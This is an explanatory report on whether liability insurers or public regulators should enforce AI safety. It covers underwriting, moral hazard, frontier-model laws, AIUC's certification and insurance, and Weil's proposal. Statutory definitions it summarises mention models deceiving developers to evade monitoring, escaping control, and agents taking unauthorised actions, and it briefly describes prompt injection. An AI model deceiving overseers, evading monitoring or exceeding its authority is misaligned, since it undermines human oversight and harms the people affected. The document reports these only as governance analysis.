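# Insurance or Direct Regulation: Who Should Enforce AI Safety?

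## What does it mean to let insurers govern AI risk?

Regulation by insurance means that insurers use premiums, conditions, monitoring and refusal of cover to make policyholders safer. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a house without locks on its doors. Several legal scholars, and some people who work for companies selling AI insurance services, propose doing the same for artificial intelligence. The insurers that pay when an AI system causes harm would also set many of the terms on which companies build and use it. The alternative is direct regulation, in which a public body sets and enforces rules, licences, reporting duties, audits and prohibitions. A country can have both, as the United States does for nuclear power. People disagree about which should play the larger role for AI and, more basically, about whether insurers would reduce the harm at all.

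### One policy, from application to claim

A company might rent a general-purpose AI model from a much larger firm, use it to build software that screens job applicants, and sell that software to employers. If the software unfairly rejects older applicants, they may sue, and the company may owe them damages. So the company looks for liability insurance, which pays damages the policyholder legally owes to others. If no court would hold the company liable, the insurer owes the applicants nothing, even if the software harmed them.

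When the company applies for cover, the insurer begins underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter will ask how many employers use the software, how the company tests it for bias and whether anyone has complained. The riskiest applicants are the least likely to answer frankly, because a company that knows its product is risky has the strongest reason to want cover. If the insurer cannot tell that company from a careful rival, it has to charge both the same. The careful company finds the price too high and goes elsewhere, leaving the insurer with bad risks at a price meant for average ones. Insurers call this adverse selection. Their one crude defence, as the legal scholar Anat Lior notes in *Insuring AI* (2022), is that they may reject a claim from a company that hid information when it applied.

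The insurer then sets the premium, the price of the policy. It is based mainly on the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost the insurer. If there were a 2 per cent chance of a $5 million payout in the coming year, the expected loss would be $100,000. The insurer might charge $150,000, because it must also pay staff and hold capital in reserve for a bad year. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a claim from decades of records, but nobody has such records for hiring software. Lior suggests starting from the record of the human work that AI replaces, on the expectation that AI will prove safer. The estimate depends heavily on that expectation, which could be wrong because a flaw in hiring software is repeated at every employer that bought it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms applicants at only one firm.

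The insurer also decides how much of a loss to leave with the company. Suppose the policy has a deductible of $250,000, the first part of any loss, which the company pays itself. The insurer pays for losses above that, up to a policy limit of $10 million in total. The policy will also have exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from cover. A standard exclusion is harm that the policyholder causes on purpose, and this insurer might also exclude any use of the software outside hiring, such as vetting tenants. It might also make cover conditional on a fresh bias test before every update.

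Much of this is meant to counter moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. Before it had cover, the company faced the whole cost of a lawsuit and might have delayed an update to run another round of tests. With cover, it has less reason to wait. The deductible and the limit keep some of its own money at stake, and the condition about bias tests forces it to run them, provided that somebody checks. The central theoretical dispute about regulation by insurance is whether such measures outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages.

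Pooling works when losses occur independently. If the insurer has sold policies to forty other AI companies and half of them rent the same underlying model, a fault in that model could bring twenty claims in one month. So the insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies, and a firm with a broader pool takes on part of the largest losses. Lior recognized the danger of simultaneous claims but thought it was smaller than in cyber insurance (cover for hacking and data breaches), because AI systems run on different platforms for different purposes. That view was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when many unrelated products run on a few firms' general-purpose models.

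Two years later a court awards rejected applicants $14 million. The company pays the first $250,000, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company owes the remaining $3.75 million. If it has only $1 million left, the applicants don't receive the other $2.75 million. A company that cannot pay the damages it could owe is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does nothing to deter it.

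The insurer typically has authority to defend and settle claims under a policy like this one, so during the lawsuit it has read the company's test results and internal messages. It now knows more about how hiring software goes wrong than it did when it set the premium. At renewal it can raise the premium (experience rating), demand a different test, or decline further cover. It can also apply what it learned to its other policyholders.

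### Developers and deployers

The screening company rents a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and sells its product to employers. The employers are deployers, businesses that use an AI system built by someone else. The screening company is both a deployer of the model and the developer of the product.

European law uses the word "provider" for roughly what this report calls a developer, and a business that deploys an AI system can become a provider depending on how it uses the system. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by a law firm for business clients, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for which Microsoft is typically the provider and its business customers are typically deployers. An employer remains a deployer if a recruiter uses Copilot to translate or summarise CVs and then judges the candidates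 personally. The employer may become a provider, with heavier duties, if its recruiting team uses Microsoft's tools to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates.

The distinction determines whose behaviour an insurance premium can change. An employer can check the software's rejections but cannot retrain the model. Lior wants developers to buy the cover, at least at first, because they are best placed to reduce the harm. But Lior admits that in cyber insurance, the businesses that use software buy the policies and the firms that write it mostly do not, even though users can do little about its flaws.

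AI insurance may follow the same path. Cristian Trout (2026) reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance services, but the research predates the job and the company did not fund it. If frontier developers stay largely outside the market, insurers may come to influence how thousands of businesses use AI but have little say over how developers train the models.

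### What direct regulation consists of

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws centre on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias in hiring software therefore falls well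 outside the definition.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, relies mainly on published safety frameworks. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using the models inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so the law does not set how safe a model must be. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework.

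SB 53 also requires incident reports, within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is stricter on this point. Under the New York State Senate's 2026 amending bill, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Fines for large developers run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also works somewhat like a licensing scheme, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It gives injured people no new right to sue, so it does not directly add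 to the damages a liability insurer might have to pay.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California and New York require no such audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit tests only compliance with the act, including whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. An underwriter would instead have to estimate how much the developer's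 models are likely to cost in claims, which is in some ways harder.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by type of use. The law firm Heuking (2026) summarises its categories as prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that carry only transparency duties, and the rest. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The screening company would almost certainly fall under employment if it sold in Europe. Article 16, reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, would then require it to meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system and keep documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed those high-risk duties. The same amendment prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child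 sexual abuse material.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that insurers could do a regulator's job predates the debate about AI. Kenneth Abraham, a scholar of insurance law, coined the phrase "surrogate regulation" for the role liability insurers came to play in controlling pollution and toxic substances. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) describes this role as one that others imposed on insurers.

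Ben-Shahar and Logue made a bolder claim, that private insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than the state does because they have better information and stronger incentives. Government inspectors see a small sample of what an industry does, and nobody pays them by results. Courts learn only what the parties choose to bring. An insurer holds large databases of past losses and competes on price, so if it finds a cheap precaution that prevents expensive accidents, it can require the precaution, cut the premium and win customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue discuss examples from product liability, workplace injuries, cars, homes, pollution and tax, and suggest extending the method to consumer contracts, food safety and financial statements. They concede that insurers' incentives do not always match society's, but other scholars dispute much more of their argument.

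Lior applied the argument to AI in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The article borrows a list of insurers' tools from earlier work by Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff. The list includes pricing by risk, underwriting, contract design, claims handling and advice on preventing losses, and the first four appear in the screening company's story. The article also takes from Ben-Shahar and Logue the idea that insurers can enforce private safety codes stricter than the law, and can do so sooner than legislators would act.

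Lior proposes fairly modest changes. Insurers would adapt the policies they already sell, and the law would require insurance only for particularly dangerous but essential activities, or where the market would otherwise fail. Governments would pay for losses too extreme for insurers to cover. Lior takes no general position on when AI companies should be liable, but thinks insurers would have the most influence under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

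Lior thinks AI accidents are insurable because they are frequent and limited in size, more like car crashes than terrorist attacks. That reasoning covers delivery robots and hiring algorithms. But Lior expected existing insurance to be inadequate for AI that matches people across many fields or improves itself, and thought such AI was decades away. The general-purpose models of 2026 already fit part of that description. Lior also warns that empirical studies do not fully support the theory, and quotes the paper *The Mirage of Regulation by Insurance*, co-written by Kenneth Abraham, which found most insurers' efforts to reduce their policyholders' risks "minimal, ineffective, or both".

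### Three positions

Some people want insurers to be the main enforcers of AI safety. The state would decide who is liable and might make insurance compulsory. Insurers, with their own money at risk, would work out the detailed safety requirements. Trout leans this way, writing that the challenge of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". But Trout still wants the state to pass transparency laws and clarify liability, and would consider compulsory cover for catastrophic risk if the industry fails to set up its own insurer.

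Others see insurance as a supplement to public rules. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, responds to news that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. It urges insurers to give full cover to clients that can document how they manage AI risk, much as cyber insurers already ask about security controls. The essay adds that this is "not an alternative to regulation". One reason to agree is that an insurer's conditions bind only the companies that buy its policies.

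Sceptics doubt that insurers will reduce AI risk much in either role. Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote the *Mirage* paper with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that push companies to become safer. An insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer, by setting premiums according to a client's size and sector or by excluding the losses it fears. Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, grants that a liability insurer sometimes does better by spending on lawyers than on safety.

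## How could insurance make an AI developer more careful?

An uninsured developer has an incentive to avoid accidents because it may have to pay for them. Liability insurance weakens that incentive by moving much of the cost to the insurer. Insurance can therefore make a developer more careful only if the insurer gives it a stronger incentive than it had without insurance, or knows something about preventing accidents that the developer does not. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often do both. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers mostly just restore the incentive that insurance weakened.

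### Better information and stronger incentives

In the Cato Institute's short version of their article, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain why an insurer has an incentive to prevent accidents. Once a policyholder has paid its premium, the insurer bears any covered loss, so it saves money whenever the policyholder avoids an accident. Competition on price gives the insurer the same incentive before the sale.

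Insurers get their information from long application forms, inspections, and industry bureaus that pool many companies' loss records. A policyholder knows best which precautions it has taken, but it often can't tell how much each precaution reduces the risk, or whether that precaution is worth the money, until an insurer puts a price on it. This argument is stronger for a factory owner considering sprinklers than for a frontier developer, which probably understands its own models better than any insurer does.

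Insurers have many tools besides those in the screening company's policy. Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to advise the owners on handling waste. Property insurers reward or require standards stricter than the local building code, and car insurers fund crash tests and have lobbied for compulsory airbags. After an accident, an insurer can supervise the repairs. An insurer could try most of this with AI. It might send security specialists to check how a developer protects its models from theft, require tests for dangerous capabilities before each release, fund research on detecting deception, or lobby to make a useful safeguard compulsory.

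An insurer can offer a discount for a safeguard and let each policyholder choose whether to adopt it, whereas an agency usually has to decide whether every company must. Companies that can adopt the safeguard cheaply will do so, and the others will pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on other people. Letting companies choose is less attractive where an accident could kill thousands, because a rich developer could pay the higher premium and go without the safeguard. An insurer can refuse to cover that developer, but this stops the developer only if the law requires insurance.

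Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that insurers have to price accurately because they lose money if they don't, whereas an agency doesn't pay for the accidents that a bad rule allows. But an insurer can avoid losses even if its premiums are right only on average. Suppose it covers two developers, one with an expected loss of $250 million a year and the other with $500 million. If both must have insurance and no insurer can tell them apart, the insurer can charge each of them $375 million and break even. The premium then gives neither developer a reason to become safer.

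The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed the article warmly for Jotwell, noted that some of its claims still awaited empirical testing.

### The reply from Abraham and Schwarcz

In their 2022 reply, Abraham and Schwarcz object that defenders of regulation by insurance make the wrong comparison. A policyholder with a deductible takes more care than one whose insurer pays for everything, but it has no more reason to take care than an uninsured company, which pays the whole loss itself. They therefore treat a deductible as a gap in the insurance, not as something the insurance achieves. The same reasoning applies to policy limits and exclusions. On this view, most of insurers' tools only limit the moral hazard that the insurance created.

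Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, similarly describe the tools as responses to adverse selection and moral hazard, but still think they can amount to regulation because of how they affect policyholders. Both sides therefore agree that insurers influence conduct, but disagree about whether accidents become rarer than they would be without insurance.

Insurers could make an AI developer more careful through coaching, research and private safety codes, which may add precautions that the developer would never have taken without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that competing insurers will pay for much of this. If one insurer spends money on making a policyholder safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that policyholder a lower premium at renewal.

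Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that a single insurer gains in the short term when its own policyholders have fewer accidents, but insurers as a group need risk to persist, since nobody buys cover against a danger that has disappeared. Compulsory insurance would reduce this concern, because companies would have to keep buying cover as the risk fell, but premiums would still shrink.

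In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a seller of AI insurance services, tries to settle when each side is right and cites evidence for both. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong signs of moral hazard when more drivers took out car insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, became 30 per cent safer. Because the drivers in the second study had insurance either way, it is good evidence that monitoring can counteract carelessness but weaker evidence that insured drivers end up safer than uninsured ones.

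### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer has $10 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its models cause an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The expected harm would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million, so the precaution would be worth $250 million a year to society, two and a half times its cost.

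Without insurance, an accident can cost the developer only the $10 billion it has. The precaution would reduce its expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, but it costs $100 million, so the developer doesn't take it. The developer is judgment-proof for the other $40 billion in damage, which the victims would bear.

Now suppose the developer has full cover, a policy that pays the whole $50 billion, with a premium equal to the expected payout. If the premium reflects how careful the developer is, it is $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The developer saves $250 million, the same amount society saves, so it buys the precaution. If the insurer instead charges $500 million whatever the developer does, the precaution saves the developer nothing. That is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured developer would still have paid for an equally effective precaution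 that cost only $30 million.

A smaller policy has a smaller effect. If the developer has $5 billion of cover and its premium depends on how careful it is, the precaution cuts the premium from $50 million to $25 million. The developer still stands to lose its own $10 billion, so the precaution also reduces its expected loss by $50 million, as it would without insurance. The total saving of $75 million is not enough to justify the precaution.

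| Developer's insurance | Yearly saving from the $100 million precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| Full cover, premium tracks care | $250 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| $5 billion policy, premium tracks care | $75 million | No |

The policy would have to provide more than $10 billion of cover for the precaution to pay for itself, and it is very unclear whether insurers would sell that much cover for AI disasters.

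The example assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for the whole $50 billion, that the developer cares only about its average yearly cost, and that its owners can lose only the assets it has today. The $5 billion policy pays out on top of those assets. The example also assumes that the insurer can pay, adds nothing to the premium for its own expenses, knows how well the precaution works, and can see whether the developer has taken it. That last assumption is probably the hardest to meet in practice.

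The developer would not choose full cover, because even with the precaution it would pay $350 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Trout therefore thinks that judgment-proof companies will not insure themselves properly unless the law requires it.

Workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees injured at work, offers some evidence on what happens when premiums stop following risk. Harrington and Danzon, in *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, found that tighter regulatory limits on premiums were followed by faster growth in losses, which suggests that injuries became more frequent or more severe. A capped premium is not quite the same as a flat one, but both weaken the link between an employer's safety and what it pays.

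### Why an uninsured developer might take too little care

Trout's framework starts from an imaginary company that is uninsured, rational and well informed, can pay for any harm it causes, and operates in a country whose courts work properly. Such a company already takes every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, so insurance cannot improve on its precautions. At best, the insurer would undo the moral hazard that its own coverage introduced, which is roughly what Abraham and Schwarcz expect.

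Real companies fall short of this ideal for various reasons, which Trout calls distortions. Where these distortions are large, insurance could have a net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers' safety efforts prevent more harm than coverage causes by encouraging carelessness. Ben-Shahar and Logue may be right in such cases.

Economists have found two reasons why a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, may take more care than the standard account predicts. T. Randolph Beard pointed out that some of the money such a company spends on safety is effectively its victims', because they would have received it if an accident bankrupted the company. This lowers the cost of safety to the company, but only slightly when accidents are rare. In the example, it takes about $500,000 off the cost of the $100 million precaution. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric identified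 a larger effect, which is that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth $15 billion to the developer's owners, an accident would cost them $25 billion in all. The precaution would then save them $125 million on average, so they would buy it even without insurance.

Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the AI industry's main distortion. In the 2025 article, Trout examined whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could cover for one company, and was surprised to find that most of the largest could. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, though Trout thought Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money. The $10 billion developer in the example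 is therefore closer to a start-up than to the largest companies.

A developer with $500 billion in assets would face the full cost of the $50 billion accident, so it would have reason to buy the precaution even without insurance. For a disaster big enough to bankrupt that developer, insurers could pay only a small share of the damages. Insurance can therefore make the richest developers safer only by correcting some problem other than their inability to pay for the damage.

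Trout finds more promise in the race for market share. Competition makes developers fix the faults that their customers notice, since a model that invents fewer facts will sell better, so Trout expects insurers to add little where the victims are the customers. But customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone attack a power grid. Such safeguards compete for money with work that wins customers. A start-up that is quickly spending its investors' cash is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than through a catastrophic accident.

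The article cites three pieces of evidence of neglect: reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that studied how to control superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is the weakest of the three, because experts can want more safety research without knowing whether developers spend less than the risk would justify.

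If a developer already expects to pay for its accidents, insurance makes it more careful only when the insurer intervenes directly, for example by refusing cover until the developer has run certain tests. An accurate premium alone would not slow the race between developers, because, as Trout concedes, such a developer faces the same trade-off when it pays an insurer instead. The insurer has no stake in which of its policyholders wins, so it has less reason than the developer to skip the tests when a rival is about to release a model. Trout expects insurers to enforce a minimum level of safety in this way, though it may still be lower than society would want.

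Another problem with safety research is that rivals can copy the results. Suppose a $400 million project would save each of four rich developers $250 million in expected damages. The project is worth $1 billion in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. A single insurer that covered all four would have a reason to pay, because it could expect to save $1 billion in claims. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would save enough to pay for the project alone, which is the objection Abraham and Schwarcz raised. Even a single insurer has limited interests, and Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they already cover.

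Founders may also underestimate the danger. If the $500 billion developer thinks the yearly chance of an accident is 0.2 per cent, the precaution appears to save it only $50 million, so it declines. An insurer that correctly puts the chance at 1 per cent can offer it a $250 million discount. Trout thinks this mistake is common among start-ups, partly because venture capital rewards risky bets. The developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is also likely to underestimate the risk most. Insurers, by contrast, tend to charge more when they are unsure, and their regulators make them plan for rare losses. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence.

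Still, a cautious insurer can be wrong, and Trout admits that insurers also lack data on AI accidents. An overconfident developer will not voluntarily buy insurance that it believes is five times too expensive.

Sharing a reputation also tempts developers to spend too little on safety. One developer's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, so each developer benefits from the others' caution while spending less on its own. Developers might also be careless if they hope for a government rescue. But Trout notes that a disaster could just as well bring harsh new regulation, and a developer that expects this has more to fear from an accident.

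### When insurers make the effort

Even where uninsured developers take too little care, insurers may do nothing about it. Whether they act depends largely on the size of the policy, because studying a policyholder closely is expensive and insurers save it for large clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. A few frontier developers with very large policies would therefore get more scrutiny than thousands of businesses with small ones.

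The size of the possible loss matters as well. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover, waiting for claims and then adjusting their prices. An insurer that could lose billions on its first claim has to study the danger before it sells cover, and more often it declines to sell. This account is consistent with the studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, in which cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, whereas cover for rare disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm.

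Liability law affects how insurers try to save money. A liability insurer saves money when nobody gets hurt, but also when an injured person cannot prove a case, so it may save more by spending on lawyers than on safety measures. Trout therefore wants clear and strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. Under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless, courts tend to compare the company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the entire industry might then prefer that no company raise the standard of care, because policyholders that fell behind would become easier to sue.

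Ben-Shahar and Logue think competition makes insurers care about safety. Abraham and Schwarcz think it leads insurers to spend too little on safety, and Trout largely agrees with them. Abraham, Schwarcz and Trout all think specialised insurers can be effective because they know one industry well. Trout prefers mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, because any savings from fewer accidents go back to the policyholders, and each has a reason to keep an eye on the others. Trout's ideal for frontier AI is a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, and Trout thinks creating one would require a carefully designed law.

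Insurers would still struggle to prevent some harms. If an injury comes to light decades later, as happened with asbestos, the developer may no longer exist, in which case no insurer can raise its premium. If criminals cause the harm, better security at one company may only lead them to target another.

Trout relies mainly on economic theory and does not measure any of these effects or compare insurance in detail with licensing or direct supervision. The argument gives some reason to think that developers with the right kind of insurance would be safer than developers with none, but it does not establish that they would be safer than developers under direct regulation.

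### Premiums that ignore care

Trout argues that even if insurers never learn to tell a careful developer from a careless one, premiums could still reduce harm by restraining the scale of risky activity. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver, for example, can drive more cautiously or drive fewer miles. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safeguards can still base premiums on the size of the developer's operations and the sectors that use its products. Trout thinks the race for market share probably leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society, so a crude charge on scale might help.

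Suppose the whole risk of the $10 billion developer's $50 billion accident comes from one model, which would bring in $300 million a year before the cost of accidents and safety. Without insurance, the developer expects accidents to cost it $100 million a year, so it releases the model, although the expected harm is $500 million. If the law requires full cover and the insurer charges $500 million, the developer does not release it. This is the right outcome because, even with the precaution, the model would cost society $350 million a year ($100 million for the precaution and $250 million in remaining harm), which is more than it would bring in.

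The crude premium leads to the wrong decision in other cases too. If the model would bring in $400 million, it would be worth releasing with the precaution, but the premium would deter the developer from releasing it. If the model would bring in $600 million, the developer would release it without the precaution, because taking the precaution wouldn't lower the premium. The premium also has to be high enough to affect the developer's decisions, and insurers competing for a new market may underprice it to win customers and collect data on claims.

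## Which proposals would make insurers the main enforcers of AI safety?

Insurers can enforce AI safety only if AI companies are pushed to buy the right insurance and someone is willing to sell it. One group of entrepreneurs expects the push to come from customers, because a business worried about an AI product may insist that the seller be insured. Other proposals would legally require frontier developers to buy insurance, but they differ on which harms it should cover and whether ordinary insurers could supply it.

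### Standards, audits and voluntary insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Cristian Trout, launched in July 2025. Its founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, call their plan an "incentive flywheel" of standards, audits and insurance. AIUC wrote a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. An audit tests a company's agent against the standard. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), the result determines whether the company can get liability cover through AIUC and how much it pays.

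Suppose the company that sells hiring software wants a large bank as a customer. The bank can't easily judge whether the software is safe, so it asks for an AIUC-1 certificate and proof of insurance. The company fixes whatever problems the audit finds because it wants the contract. If it refuses to fix them, it will pay more for insurance or go without, and it may lose the bank. But it can still sell to any employer that doesn't ask for the certificate or insurance, since no public body is involved.

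In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give an example of customers influencing AI companies. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. This is good evidence that AI companies will compete to cover losses their customers fear. It is weaker evidence that they will do the same for harm to strangers, because customers have little reason to pay extra to protect people they will never deal with.

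AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, grouped under data and privacy, safety, security, reliability, accountability, and society. Some address problems that older certifications leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. The standard is modeled on SOC 2, an audit report that software companies commonly show to corporate customers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the certificate's weight will depend partly on how AIUC governs it and whether the market accepts it.

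AIUC announced its first policy, sold to the AI voice agent company ElevenLabs, in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that it covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Kvist said in Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that the certification also addresses unauthorised actions and security flaws. The "world's first" label applies at most to agents, because the German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

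Established insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, so they presumably bear most of the loss if the agents fail. The usual argument for trusting an insurer's judgment is that it pays for its own mistakes, and this probably applies more to them than to AIUC. If AIUC-1 turns out to be too lenient, AIUC will lose its reputation and perhaps its partners, but the insurers will presumably pay most of the claims.

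Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, extend the plan to the whole insurance industry. They point out that insurers already carry a lot of AI risk as "silent coverage", because they may have to pay for AI losses under older policies that never mention AI. They want insurers to sell policies that cover AI explicitly and to set prices using tests of how agents perform, because records of past claims go out of date too quickly. Insurers would also pool data on incidents, keep testing agents after selling a policy, and ask for a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Trout and colleagues expect that a business could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on all this.

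This plan is largely voluntary, but the report recommends that governments make companies disclose severe AI incidents and suggests that insurance regulators set a date for ending silent coverage.

But the plan would put much more pressure on businesses that build products from frontier models than on the developers of those models. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model developer. An insurer would then have reason to care whether the hiring company checks its software for bias, but no direct reason to care how the developer trained the underlying model.

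The ElevenLabs policy is also a poor fit for Trout's theory, which predicts that insurers will add little where the victims are the customers. False statements by a customer-service agent are close to a standard case of this. The policy may still be useful to buyers who can't judge an agent themselves, and it may help insurers learn the business, but it is a weak test of whether insurance can prevent a catastrophe.

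### Who works for AIUC

Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, led product work at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he advised insurers, and then chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. He remains on METR's board. Trout consulted for AIUC before becoming a research fellow there. Fortune (2025) lists the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors in AIUC's first funding round, which raised $15 million. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026.

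AIUC would probably gain from a law that made AI insurance compulsory, since insurers would then quickly need standards and audits. That is a reason to check its staff's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and Trout worked out the main ones before joining the company.

Gabriel Weil proposes a different kind of compulsory insurance. He is an assistant professor at the University of Houston Law Center and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and he advises legislators on AI policy. He does not work for AIUC, but he co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with 36 others, including people from insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout, the corresponding author, takes responsibility for the whole report.

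### Weil's insurers in the verifier's place

Several American bills would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers against safety outcomes. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. Weil would have an insurer do the verifying. An insurer also depends on the developer for business, but it has to pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous developer.

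The law would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, which would vary with their circumstances. Before covering a developer, an insurer would examine how much computing power the developer used to train its models, how the models performed in capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer planned to release them. The insurer could hire its own specialists for this or pay an independent firm. Weil thinks an independent evaluator would behave better than an IVO would, because the insurer paying it would lose money if the evaluation was wrong.

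The insurer would then set a premium and write safety rules into the policy. It would monitor the developer during the year and could require repairs as a condition of further cover. If it couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, it would charge more. Weil describes this surcharge as "a tax on opacity and misalignment", because a developer could reduce it by making its systems easier to evaluate.

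A policy would last a year and cover all of the developer's operations, so the insurer wouldn't need to write a new one for every model or routine update. The insurer would have to reassess the developer if the developer began a new frontier training run, if its models showed capabilities beyond those already tested, or if it released a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that allow anyone to run the model on their own computers. Releasing them warrants reassessment because the developer can't take them back if the insurer later objects.

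A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance would have to slow down or change what it was doing, which Weil regards as the system working properly. Unlike certification under some of the IVO bills, buying insurance would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Weil suggests adding the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 that already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. In the essay, Weil doesn't specify a penalty for developers that operate without insurance.

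Weil's case depends partly on the government needing little expertise. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims and followed the usual rules of conduct, while the insurers decided which developers were safe enough. But officials can't sensibly set the minimum without some idea of how much harm a developer could do. The amount matters because a requirement of $1 billion would give insurers much less reason to study a developer than a requirement of $20 billion.

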